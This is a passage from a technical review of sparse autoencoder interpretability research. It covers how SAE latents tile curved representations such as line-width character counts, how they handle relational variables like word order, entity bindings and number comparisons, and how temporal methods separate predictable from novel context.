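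Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay on a twisting curve rather than a straight line, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. A linear probe still predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Ten latents cover overlapping parts of the curve. One fires when the count is between about 35 and 55, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges get wider as the count increases, and usually two or three latents are active at a time. A reconstruction from these ten alone follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

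Describing any point in a six-dimensional space with one antipodal pair per axis would take 12 latents, with up to six active at once. The tiling uses ten latents, and usually only two or three of them are active.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the curve. The first is that a curve can keep 150 values distinguishable in only a few dimensions. Along a single line, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1, and the model's normalisation would squeeze the differences between values. Giving each value its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions.

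The second reason is that a curve makes comparison easier. The model has to compare the current count $i$ with the line width $k$, which it stores at the previous line break along a similar curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other. In a simplified version where both are circles and each character adds an angle $\omega$, the inner product that determines attention is

$$\cos\big(\omega(k-i-\varepsilon)\big),$$

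where $\varepsilon$ is the offset that the rotation introduces. It is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the number remaining, and their outputs activate latents for how close the end of the line is. Before these heads act, the relation exists only between the vectors of two tokens, where an SAE cannot detect it. Afterwards it is in the current token's residual stream, and the dictionary does have latents for it.

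Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace for the count had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average vector for the true count with the one for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

The study is also good evidence that sparse dictionaries can help researchers find the variables a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching without a dictionary and made little progress, partly because they were looking for a mixture of position and line width that the model does not represent cleanly. The latents led them to the right variables. But dozens of latents at first seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the differences between them became clear only when the researchers tested them on text with known counts. They call the extra work of understanding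 many small pieces a "complexity tax".

Latents had very similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes, so the tiles do not simply become finer as the dictionary grows. This may be because extra latents reduce the L1 penalty very little. In the circle example, going from ten latents to 50 lowers the average only from 1.03 to 1.00. There was some splitting, however, with three latents covering counts of about 20 to 45. One fires for all line widths, one mainly for wide lines and one mainly near the end of the line. Labelling all three "character 20 to 45" would leave out that two of them also depend on the width.

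The result extends to open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports latents with hill-shaped responses to the character count in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, such as one in Llama that peaks near character 62. The responses were less clean in GPT-2, which rarely predicts the line breaks correctly. Automatically generated descriptions of these latents often missed their positional role. T-Tech wrapped every text to 150 characters, so the characters used and the characters remaining always add up to about 150, and the experiment cannot show which of the two a latent tracks.

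### Other ordered variables

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested whether the same pattern holds for other ordered variables: bracket nesting depth, Python indentation depth, a cell's position in a table, and a number's order of magnitude. They averaged the activations for each value and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance between the averages. They also ranked latents by how much their activation varied with the value, and examined the top 20. They called a latent selective if its peak activation was more than three times its mean, and monotonic if its activation rose or fell more or less steadily as the value increased.

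| Variable | Best probe score on new text, three models | Components for 90% of variance | Selective latents in the top 20, Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Monotonic latents in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 53–57% accuracy | 1 | 15 and 9 | 4 and 5 |
| Indentation | 94–95% accuracy | 2–3 | 7 and 8 | 4 and 4 |
| Table row | 75–82% accuracy | 1–4 | 8 and 10 | 2 and 1 |
| Size of a number | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 | 12 and 10 | 0 and 0 |

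They conclude that SAE latents tile bracket depth cleanly, tile indentation and table rows less well, and form no orderly family for the size of a number. They tentatively suggest that a variable has a simple geometry when the model can compute it from the current token. Indentation and table rows require information from other positions, and the size of a number requires the model to interpret the digits.

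The bracket result is less secure than it looks because the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, while the one for depth 0 is distinct. A single outlier among otherwise similar averages can put most of the variance in one component, whether or not the model represents depths 4 and 5 differently. The probe for depth was over 99% accurate on its training data but only 53% to 57% on new data. The explanation also fits brackets poorly, since an opening bracket can occur at any depth and its depth depends on the brackets before it, which makes nesting depth a relational variable by definition.

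The negative result for numbers is also uncertain. Under tiling, a latent that covers a middle range should not be monotonic, so the absence of monotonic latents does not count against tiling. The erratic responses that Bassi and Tomar describe are better evidence against it. But Bassi and Tomar excluded latents active on at most 5% of tokens, which could have removed latents for rare values, such as numbers in the hundreds of millions.

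For every variable, replacing the activation's component in the three main directions with that of a token with a different value greatly reduced the probe's score. Doing the same with three random directions had almost no effect in nearly every case. These results show where the information is, but not whether the model uses it.

### The penalty or the curve

SAEs represent distance from a sentence boundary and characters left in a line, both of which depend on other tokens, so the evidence on position does not support the strong claim that a sparsity penalty removes relational variables. However, SAEs often lack a single latent whose value is the position. For broad, roughly straight variables, information is lost mainly at low values, where the activation rule sets the latent to zero. For curved variables, SAEs keep most of the information but divide it among several latents.

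*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strength of the sparsity constraint determines how an SAE divides a curve. One experiment used data made of sums of a few known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, and varied only the number of latents that TopK allowed to be active. When very few could be active, the SAE split each shape among latents that it also used for other shapes. When about four could be active, a small group of latents covered each whole shape. With more, many redundant latents fired at each point, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. A weaker constraint therefore does not always make a curved variable easier to read.

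They also found dilution in five kinds of SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B. The variables studied included years, days of the week and temperatures, but not position. On the curve for years, some latents fire once every ten years, following the last digit, while others follow the decade. Reconstructing such curves took many more latents than the curves have dimensions.

A different sparsity constraint can keep a curve in one unit instead of splitting it across several. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups latents into blocks and limits the number of active blocks, so a variable can use every direction in its block without counting further towards the limit. In a test on artificial data, the best-matching block recovered 93% to 97% of a shape's variance, compared with about 53% for a standard TopK SAE. The score is calculated for one unit at a time, so the lower figure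 reflects fragmentation more than lost information. The artificial data also followed the structure that block methods assume. Still, the shapes were equally curved for both methods, which suggests that curvature leads to fragmentation mainly when the sparsity constraint treats each direction as a separate feature.

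## Relative magnitude, order and pairing

A token's position relates it to a boundary in the text, while other relations hold between two items, such as which word came first, which number is larger, or which city goes with which person. A model can store such a relation without a direction of its own, either by varying how strongly each item appears in the activation vector or by adding up parts that mark each item's role. An SAE could then have a latent for every item and none for the relation, even though the latents together determine it.

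### Two items with different weights

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors for two words, A and B. A model stores "A then B" as $0.7a+0.3b$ and "B then A" as $0.3a+0.7b$. An SAE with one latent per word can reconstruct both vectors perfectly. The table also shows the codes under the L1 penalty with $\lambda=0.4$, which subtracts 0.2 from each value, as before.

| Stored vector | Exact values of latents A and B | Values under L1 | Latents active under L1 |
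|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7a+0.3b$ | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.1 | A and B |
| $0.3a+0.7b$ | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.1 and 0.5 | A and B |
| $0.85a+0.15b$ | 0.85 and 0.15 | 0.65 and 0 | A only |

The same latents are active in the first two rows, so only their values show the order. The penalty changes the ratio from 7:3 to 5:1 but leaves the difference at 0.4. In the last row, where the weights are more uneven, it removes the weaker word.

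The first vector equals $0.5(a+b)+0.2(a-b)$ and the second equals $0.5(a+b)-0.2(a-b)$, so the sign of the component along $a-b$ encodes the order of these two words. Another pair of words would have a different direction, so there is no general direction for order here.

An SAE could still represent word order by using different latents for different orders. A latent with encoder direction $a$ and a threshold of 0.5 fires only when A comes first. But with three or more possible words, no single ReLU latent can fire only when A comes second, because the component along $a$ is then 0.3, which lies between 0 for phrases without A and 0.7 for phrases that begin with A. Alternatively, the SAE could have one latent for each ordered pair. This lowers L0 from 2 to 1 and the sum of latent values from 1 to 0.76, but 100 words would need 9,900 latents instead of 100.

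### Order in a small transformer

Attention can easily produce weights like these, because the output of an attention head is a weighted average of vectors computed from other tokens. *Order by Scale*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, reports that a small transformer with attention layers and no MLPs uses such weights to represent order. The model had to copy an ordered pair of tokens, and it stored the pair as a weighted sum. Additive matrix binding would instead use a separate direction for each role. *Order by Scale* presents its result as the first controlled demonstration of such a mechanism in an attention-only transformer.

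The mechanism depends on relative magnitude, whereas earlier work on recurrent networks found one that depends on absolute magnitude. A researcher would therefore need to compare the two latents to determine the order, instead of reading either one alone. For example, halving the whole vector $0.7a+0.3b$ gives latent values of 0.35 and 0.15. Their ratio still gives the order, but 0.35 is close to 0.3, the value that A would normally have in second place.

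A follow-up from an ICML 2026 workshop, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, trained SAEs on this model. In one SAE, the value of a single latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first token than to the second, so it accounts for about 65% of the variance in that difference. For 98% of latents, the absolute correlation was below 0.004. Many of these latents may rarely fire, which would keep their correlations low because the attention difference changes on every input.

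Scaling the latent made the model swap its two output tokens in 49.8% of all cases, and in 77.8% of cases where the latent was active. If scaling has no effect when the latent is zero, the latent must have been active in about 64% of cases, which would make it dense, at least on the toy model's data. The SAE therefore kept a dense relational variable even though it was trained with a sparsity constraint.

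It is surprising that one latent can track the order of many different pairs, given that $a-b$ changes from pair to pair. One possible explanation is that the attention head copies information about position along with the tokens. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are vectors for the first and second positions, the head's output would be

$$0.7(a+p_1)+0.3(b+p_2),$$

and its component along $p_1-p_2$ would reflect the difference in attention whatever the words were. The model would then have a general direction for order after all, in addition to the weights on the words. Removing that direction and checking whether the model still copied pairs in the right order would show how much it relies on each.

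### An address made of two parts

Another toy experiment, reported in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, also from an ICML 2026 workshop, studied how a model keeps track of pairings in facts such as "Alice lives in Paris" and "Bob lives in London". A project write-up, *Investigating Relational Composition*, gives the details. The model was an attention-only transformer with two layers, two heads per layer and 256 dimensions. Each prompt had between five and eight facts, each made up of an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma. It ended with a query that named a relation and an entity, and the model had to supply the matching second entity. The query reversed the order used in the facts, so the model could not succeed just by continuing a repeated sequence. The model reached 100% accuracy after training on 16 million examples.

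In the first layer, one attention head collects the entity and relation at each comma. The write-up calls this combination the address. The other head collects the second entity, the payload. To find out how the model builds an address, the researchers averaged the first head's output for each of 1,000 combinations of entity $E$ and relation $R$ and fitted

$$\text{address}(E,R)\approx\mu+u_E+v_R,$$

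where $\mu$ is a shared average, $u_E$ depends only on the entity and $v_R$ only on the relation. This sum explained 99.8% of the variance between combinations.

The second layer finds the right fact by comparing the query with each address. A simplified version shows why a sum is enough. If all the $u$ and $v$ vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and $\mu$ is left out, the inner product between a query for $(E,R)$ and a stored address $(E',R')$ is

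$$(u_E+v_R)\cdot(u_{E'}+v_{R'})=[E=E']+[R=R'],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the equality holds and 0 otherwise. The right fact scores 2, a fact that shares only the entity or only the relation scores 1, and any other scores 0. In the trained model, each head in the second layer gave the correct comma the highest score in every test prompt.

Interventions confirmed that the address determines which payload the model retrieves. After an address matching the query was copied onto the wrong fact, the model no longer favoured either payload. When the original address was also corrupted, the model switched to the wrong fact's payload. The average gap between the two payloads' scores went from 24.46 in favour of the right one to 24.49 in favour of the wrong one.

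### What the SAEs recovered

The researchers then trained SAEs with 1,024 latents on the output of the address head and on the residual stream after the first layer. They used BatchTopK, a form of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per vector across a batch, here at eight. For each value of a variable, they found the latent that identified it best and recorded that latent's F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the latent's activations that fall on cases with that value, and recall, the share of cases with that value on which the latent is active.

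| Where the SAE was trained | Variable | Accuracy of a linear probe | Average F1 of the best latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address head | Entity | 100% | 0.585 |
| Address head | Relation | 100% | 0.778 |
| Residual stream | Payload | 100% | 0.958 |
| Residual stream | Whole address | 100% | 0.195 |

The SAE at the residual stream explained about 99.7% of the variance, and the one at the address head about 99.9%. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* also reports that the reconstructions preserved the model's full accuracy on the task. The SAEs had therefore kept the addresses but spread each one over several latents. This case is clearer than most because the researchers knew what the model computed and could check every variable.

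The score of 0.195 looks like the worst failure, but it is about what a perfect dictionary of parts would get. There are 100 possible payloads, so the 1,000 addresses probably combine 100 entities with ten relations. Suppose a latent fires exactly when the entity is Alice. As a detector for one of Alice's ten addresses, it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, so its F1 is

$$\frac{2\times 0.1\times 1}{0.1+1}\approx 0.18.$$

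A dictionary with one perfect latent per entity and one per relation would therefore have a joint score of about 0.18 on whole addresses, and a much worse dictionary could score the same.

The scores for the parts are more damaging. The SAE scored 0.585 on entities and 0.778 on relations, whereas the same flawless dictionary would score 1 on both. The number of active latents might partly explain the gap. At the address head, two latents are enough for an entity and a relation, with the decoder bias supplying the shared average. BatchTopK allowed eight on average, and nothing in its training objective rewards using fewer, so the SAE could divide an entity among several overlapping latents without penalty.

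Repeating the experiment with different limits would test this explanation. With two active latents at the address head, the SAE might learn clean entities and relations. With one, it would have to represent each address with a single latent, which is just possible with 1,024 latents and 1,000 addresses. The joint score could then rise to nearly 1 without any change to the model. A low score for whole addresses at one setting therefore depends partly on that setting.

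### Whether every pair needs its own latent

It isn't obvious that an SAE should have a latent for each address, because the model builds the address by adding two parts, and the second layer can use it as a sum. Separate latents for entities and relations would describe this more faithfully than 1,000 latents for their combinations. They would also show that "Alice lives in" and "Alice works in" are about the same person, which a dictionary of whole addresses would hide.

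Other researchers have criticised SAEs for the opposite tendency. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* examines the argument that the sparsity penalty can lead SAEs to learn common combinations instead of the true underlying features. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this may get worse as dictionaries grow, because a larger SAE has more latents available for individual combinations, such as "red square".

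*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) gives evidence from language models that large dictionaries contain such combinations. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. They found that the latents of a larger SAE often broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. If an SAE learned one latent per address in the toy model, a meta-SAE should be able to separate those latents into entities and relations in the same way. If the SAE learned only the parts, a meta-SAE would have nothing to separate, and a researcher would have to notice which parts were active together.

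Reading the parts together works in this toy model because each comma holds one fact. If the latents for "Alice", "lives in" and "Paris" are active at the same comma, they belong to the same fact. But if a model added two facts together at one token, using one vector for each person and each city, swapping the cities would leave the sum unchanged, as with the duck and the capybara. No method could then recover the pairing from the sum alone.

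So the lack of a latent for each address is not a fault in itself, though it can mislead researchers who score latents one at a time. F1 can also miss relations that depend on how active a latent is, as with the graded latents described above, because it requires a yes-or-no reading of each latent.

### From toy models to language models

These experiments show that a transformer can learn to store relations in weights or sums, and that an SAE can reconstruct such activations almost perfectly without a clean latent for the relation. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in language models. The toy models have no MLPs, so they lack the component that most easily turns two quantities into a new direction for their relation. Their data are also unusually uniform. In real text, "Paris" and "France" occur together far more often than most pairs of names, so an SAE is more likely to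 learn a joint latent for them.

Even small models can store ordered information in different ways. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained small transformers only on comparisons between neighbours in a hidden ordering, such as A < B and B < C. These models stored rank along a single line. This would be much easier for an SAE to capture than the copying model's representation, because any two items can be compared by their positions along one direction.

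### Comparing numbers

Number comparison is the best-studied example in larger models. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) questions such as whether $5.7\times10^2$ is larger than 580. Linear probes at the end of the question identified the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time, while the models' answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Another probe predicted the logarithm of the ratio between the numbers, so the activations also contained information about how much larger one number was.

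The models seem to encode which number is larger in addition to the numbers themselves. Yuchi and colleagues estimated each number with a separate probe and compared the estimates, which did no better than chance when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. The direct probe for "larger" did much better than this method in four of the seven models. But the models answered poorly, so an SAE with no latent for "larger" might have missed nothing the models used.

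Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced a comparison that the model does use. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, pairs of two-digit numbers and asked for the maximum. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, where the residual stream contains approximately

$$v_1f_1(y_1)+v_2f_2(y_2).$$

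Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two numbers, $f_1$ and $f_2$ convert each number into a strength, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly perpendicular directions for the first and second positions. This combines the two forms of storage in the toy models, with direction encoding a number's position and strength encoding its size. An SAE might therefore have latents for both numbers without having one for "larger".

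MLP neurons in layer 14 then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these results. After layer 15, a single direction encodes which number is larger, and changing it changes the model's answer. This variable is relational. When Hindupur and colleagues copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, not 60, so the activations encoded which position to choose rather than which value.

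This predicts that an SAE at layer 14, before the MLP, should spread the comparison over latents whose values matter. After layer 15, one latent or an antipodal pair could represent it directly. Bassi and Tomar found no orderly latents for the size of a number, but that doesn't settle the second prediction, because the position of the larger number is a simpler variable than either number's size.

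Labels for latents are harder to interpret when the model compares three numbers. Qwen uses one direction to store whether the second number is larger than the first, and another to store whether the third is the largest. Both are true for 10, 60 and 80. A researcher who had looked only at pairs might label a latent for the first direction "the second number is the maximum", which would be wrong here because the third number is the maximum.

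### Comparison latents in language models

Gurnee and colleagues found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that depend on a comparison. The model estimates how many characters remain in a line, then has to determine whether the next word will fit. In one prompt, eight characters remained and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten, including the space before it and the full stop after it. The latent that most influenced the line-break prediction fires when the next word would exceed the line. Its main inputs were a latent for the approaching end of the line and one for the word "aluminum".

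Other latents in the same dictionary fire only when the next word just barely fits, and they make a line break less likely. When a model stores a difference along one straight line, an L1 penalty tends to set such near-ties to zero. The penalty does not always leave this gap, because the model can represent close cases separately, and the dictionary can then have a latent for them. Both kinds of latent belong to larger families, so none of them alone represents "too long" for every word and line width.

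Late in the model, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

A smaller study by the interpretability company Goodfire, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, gives less clear results. Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small and gave the model the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", for which a sensible continuation is a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found individual neurons that favour years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire varied the starting year and measured which continuations each transcoder unit favoured.

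| Unit | Starting years that activate it | Continuations it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | No clear dependence on the year | Above 12, especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | From 10 to about 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Small numbers, against the task |

Unit 425104 has the most influence on the continuation 18. Its measured effect hardly depends on the starting year, and it favours 62 even when the war began in 1790. Its top examples suggest a comparison because in ordinary text it responds most strongly before larger years. But by itself it only favours large numbers, and the comparison comes from its combination with units that respond to particular starting years. Goodfire suggests that measuring each unit in isolation may have hidden interactions between them.

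The narrow units look like entries in a lookup table partly because of how Goodfire chose them. It selected units for their influence on the single prompt with 1711, which favours units specific to 11. Selecting them by their average influence over all starting years would show how much of the comparison is general.

### Keeping track of entities

There seems to be no comparable SAE test of how a large language model links entities to their attributes. The nearest candidates are the context-binding latents that Sun and colleagues found, but these follow the current topic of a text, which is quite different from linking Alice to Paris and Bob to London.

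Feng and Steinhardt's shared identifiers suggest how such a test could work. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes an intervention for prompts that list two entities with their attributes and then name one of the entities again. The researchers average the activations at that final name over many prompts, separately for entities from the first and second pairs. They then subtract one average, add the other, and check whether the model gives the other entity's attribute. They compute the averages on half the entities and test on the other half to ensure that the vectors don't depend on particular names.

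An SAE trained on the same activations may or may not have a latent for the direction given by the difference between the two averages. If changing a single latent had the same effect on new names, the SAE would have isolated the identifier. If it took several latents, the identifier would be spread across them, as the addresses are in the toy model. Even a latent that isolated the identifier would be easy to mislabel, because it would respond to Alice in one text and to Bob in another, depending on who came first.

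## Salience relative to the context

An item can be salient because it differs from what came before, like a word in capitals in a lower-case paragraph, or because it dominates the context, like a topic that recurs throughout a text. In both cases, its salience depends on many earlier tokens.

Suppose the vector for a word in capitals is $2u$, where $u$ is the direction for capital letters. The word's vector adds nothing new in a headline set in capitals, where the earlier vectors also contain $2u$, but all of it is new in an ordinary paragraph, where the earlier vectors have no component along $u$. An SAE that encodes one vector at a time activates the same latents for the word in both places, unless the model has already added a direction for "unlike the surrounding text".

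### A prior that ignores order

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues argue that SAEs suit this kind of information badly because their objective treats each token position as independent. Over a text of $T$ tokens, the objective adds up one sparsity penalty per token. Under the Bayesian reading of the penalty, a sum of penalties corresponds to a product of priors:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{T}\exp\!\big(-\beta\,S(z_t)\big),$$

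where $z_t$ is the code at position $t$. Every factor has the same form, so the prior expects the number of active latents to follow the same distribution at token 5 as at token 500. TopK is stricter and requires exactly $k$ active latents at both. BatchTopK fixes only the average, so a late token can have more if other tokens have fewer.

The prior still allows the latents to be dependent. An encoder gives similar codes to similar vectors, so if a model's vectors change little from one token to the next, the latents will be correlated too. With an L1 or L0 penalty, an SAE can also use more latents on later tokens if this reduces the error enough. But the objective does not reward continuity. Keeping one topic latent active for 50 tokens incurs the same penalty as using 50 different latents in turn, if their values are equal.

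### How activations change along a text

To find out whether activations fit the prior, Lubana and colleagues took vectors from the same position in many texts, scaled them to unit length and estimated their intrinsic dimension,

$$d_t=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_t\cdot x'_t)^2\big]},$$

where $x_t$ and $x'_t$ come from two different texts. If the vectors spread their energy evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, $d_t$ equals $k$. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, it rose steadily with position. It stayed almost constant when they shuffled the positions within each text. They conclude that later tokens contain more features, so a fixed level of sparsity becomes too strict.

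The measure doesn't establish this, because it compares different texts and does not count the features in a single vector. Suppose every vector contains one feature, chosen at random from 100 perpendicular ones. Two texts then have the same feature 1% of the time, so $d_t$ is 100, yet one latent is enough to represent each token. The rise may just mean that texts become less alike as they go on. A more direct test would be to train an SAE with an L0 penalty and record how many latents it uses at each position.

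The other main measurement is how much a vector overlaps with its context. Lubana and colleagues projected each vector onto the space spanned by the vectors before it. With 500 tokens of context, the projection accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Some overlap is inevitable, since 500 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would account for about 22% if the variance were equal in all of them. The projection's weights are also fitted to the current vector, so the result shows how much of that vector the context could supply, not how much one could predict in advance. Even so, a figure as high as 80% suggests that much of what a token's vector contains was already present in earlier vectors.

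### Neighbouring points with different latents

Lubana and colleagues also describe what an SAE does when its sparsity budget is too small. Suppose the activations near a point $x$ vary smoothly in $m$ independent directions, and the SAE can use $K$ latents at a time. With one fixed set of $K$ latents, the reconstruction can vary in at most $K$ directions. If $K<m$, an SAE that reconstructs the activations accurately must therefore use different sets of latents for some points near $x$, which they call support switching.

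For example, take points in a plane with one latent for each of two perpendicular axes, and allow only one latent to be active:

| Point | Code with $K=1$ | Code with $K=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.51, 0) | (0.51, 0.49) |
| (0.49, 0.51) | (0, 0.51) | (0.49, 0.51) |

The two points have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but their codes have a similarity of zero when $K=1$. The reconstruction with $K=1$ is poor in this small example, and a real SAE would add latents for directions in between, as it does when it tiles a curve of positions. The set of active latents would still change from one tile to the next.

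The original version of the paper states the proposition for $K\le m$, but its proof covers only $K<m$. When $K=m$, switching isn't always necessary, since one latent can represent every point on the positive half of a line. The version that Lubana and colleagues published at ICLR 2026 omits the proposition from its main text.

It is harder to tell whether $K$ is smaller than $m$ in practice. The rise in intrinsic dimension doesn't show whether it is, because $m$ describes variation around a single point. In the example of 100 perpendicular features, the vectors lie on 100 separate lines, so $m$ is 1 even though $d_t$ is 100. The result also matters little at very small scales, where a fixed set of latents makes only a small error.

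### Separating the predictable from the novel

The alternative that Lubana and colleagues propose, Temporal Feature Analysis, gives the dictionary access to earlier tokens. It splits each code into a predictable part $z_{p,t}$ and a novel part $z_{n,t}$:

$$\hat x_t=D\,(z_{p,t}+z_{n,t}),\qquad z_{n,t}=\sigma\big(D^{\mathsf T}(x_t-D\,z_{p,t})\big).$$

An attention layer produces the predictable part by blending information from earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the current token. An ordinary SAE encoder with TopK or BatchTopK then encodes the remainder, which is the novel part. Only the novel part has to be sparse, and only its prior treats positions as independent.

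This comes close to measuring departure from the context directly. In the example of capital letters, the novel part would contain none of $2u$ in the headline, because the context would already supply it, and all of $2u$ in the ordinary paragraph.

On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as a BatchTopK SAE. Its normalised squared error was 0.139 on web text, 0.139 on simple stories and 0.152 on code, compared with 0.139, 0.152 and 0.149 for the SAE. On web text, the predictable part accounted for about 80% of the reconstruction's length. Lubana and colleagues note that this matches the 80% from their projections, but the projections measured variance. The predictable part explained 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the novel part. A version trained with the predictable part alone explained 40%. Much of the predictable part therefore seems to be a large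 component that changes little from token to token.

The predictable code uses about 2,000 dictionary elements, so it is far from sparse. But these elements vary together, and the code's effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions in which it varies) is only 20 to 30, compared with about 400 for the novel code. A limit on rank may therefore suit slowly changing information better than a limit on the number of active latents.

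### Events, ambiguous sentences and dialogue

Lubana and colleagues tested whether the two parts separate slow from fast information. They used a Fourier transform to split the activations on short stories into slowly and quickly changing components with about equal energy. They then compared each component with each code using CKA, a score that is higher when two representations treat the same pairs of tokens as similar.

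| Code | Similarity to the slow component | Similarity to the fast component |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The ordinary SAEs are related to both components, but more closely to the fast one. In a further test, GPT-5 wrote 50 stories with abrupt scene changes and labelled the events in them. Predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events, while SAE codes had low similarity in both cases.

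An SAE can represent an event even when the whole codes of the tokens in it have low similarity. If 20 equally strong latents are active on each token, and two of them stay on throughout the event while the other 18 differ from token to token, the codes of any two tokens in the event have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. The two constant latents could still identify the event perfectly.

The next test used garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards the wrong grammatical structure. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, but most readers first take it as a noun. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the codes over the subject, verb and object phrases and measured how similar the averages were. The similarities changed sharply between the two versions for ordinary SAEs and for novel codes, but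 hardly at all for predictable codes. Token clusters based on predictable codes also matched the correct structure, while those based on SAE codes matched the misleading one.

They interpret this as evidence that the predictable code captures the correct structure. But a code that was less sensitive to individual words would also give stable similarities. Gemma also processes text from left to right, so its vector for "man" can't depend on the later words "the boat". The stability of the predictable code is therefore weak evidence about how the model resolves the ambiguity.

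A test with random words is easier to interpret because only the context determines the right answer. Lubana and colleagues placed nine unrelated words on a three-by-three grid and gave Gemma a 500-word random walk between neighbouring words. As the walk went on, the model's predictions came to follow the grid. A two-dimensional projection of the predictable codes recovered the grid's layout, while the other codes recovered it only partly. Replacing the last token's representation with that of another word changed the model's predictions as expected for four of the nine words. The same intervention on the novel code also worked for two of those four, but the ordinary SAEs gave essentially no control over the predictions.

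The dialogue test used the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations and projected the codes onto a two-dimensional map with UMAP, which is designed to keep similar points close together. Only the predictable codes clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. They also followed a smoother path through a conversation, with a tortuosity (a measure of how much a path winds) of about 2, compared with 25 to 30 for the ordinary SAEs and the novel code. The dictionaries were trained on the base version of Gemma but were used here on its chat version.

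A blend of earlier vectors tends to be smooth whether or not it captures anything about the dialogue. For example, an average of the last 100 vectors changes at each step by one hundredth of the difference between the vector entering the window and the one leaving it. The attention layer can change its weights more abruptly, but the comparison still needs a control that averages ordinary latents over time.

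### The cost, and a simpler control

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, give a less favourable account of the trade-offs of Temporal Feature Analysis. They trained it and a BatchTopK SAE on the same number of tokens, with 16,384 latents each. Like Smith and colleagues, they scored interpretability using a language model's explanations of the latents. For Temporal Feature Analysis, they scored only the novel part.

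| | Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | Pythia-160M, Temporal Feature Analysis | Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | Gemma 2 2B, Temporal Feature Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Interpretability score | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Parameters, millions | 25 | 1,086 | 76 | 1,112 |

The attention layer accounts for nearly all the extra parameters. Luo and colleagues are proposing a competing method. The results for Gemma conflict with the equal reconstruction that Lubana and colleagues report, so the training setup may matter a great deal. Lubana and colleagues themselves describe some unstable runs, in which the novel part suddenly took over the reconstruction and left the predictable part useless. This happened often with Llama until they switched from TopK to BatchTopK.

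Luo and colleagues also ran something close to the missing control. They joined passages on different subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and trained linear probes to identify the current subject from the latents. With all the latents of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on Gemma, the probe's AUC was 0.79. They then replaced each latent's value with a running average,

$$h_t=\lambda\,h_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,a_t,$$

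where $a_t$ is its value at the current token and $\lambda$ sets how slowly the average changes. With $\lambda=0.9$ the AUC rose to 0.91. Averaging ruined the reconstruction, but the encoder was unchanged, so the information about the subject must have been present in the ordinary latents. A researcher looking at one token at a time would have seen only part of it.

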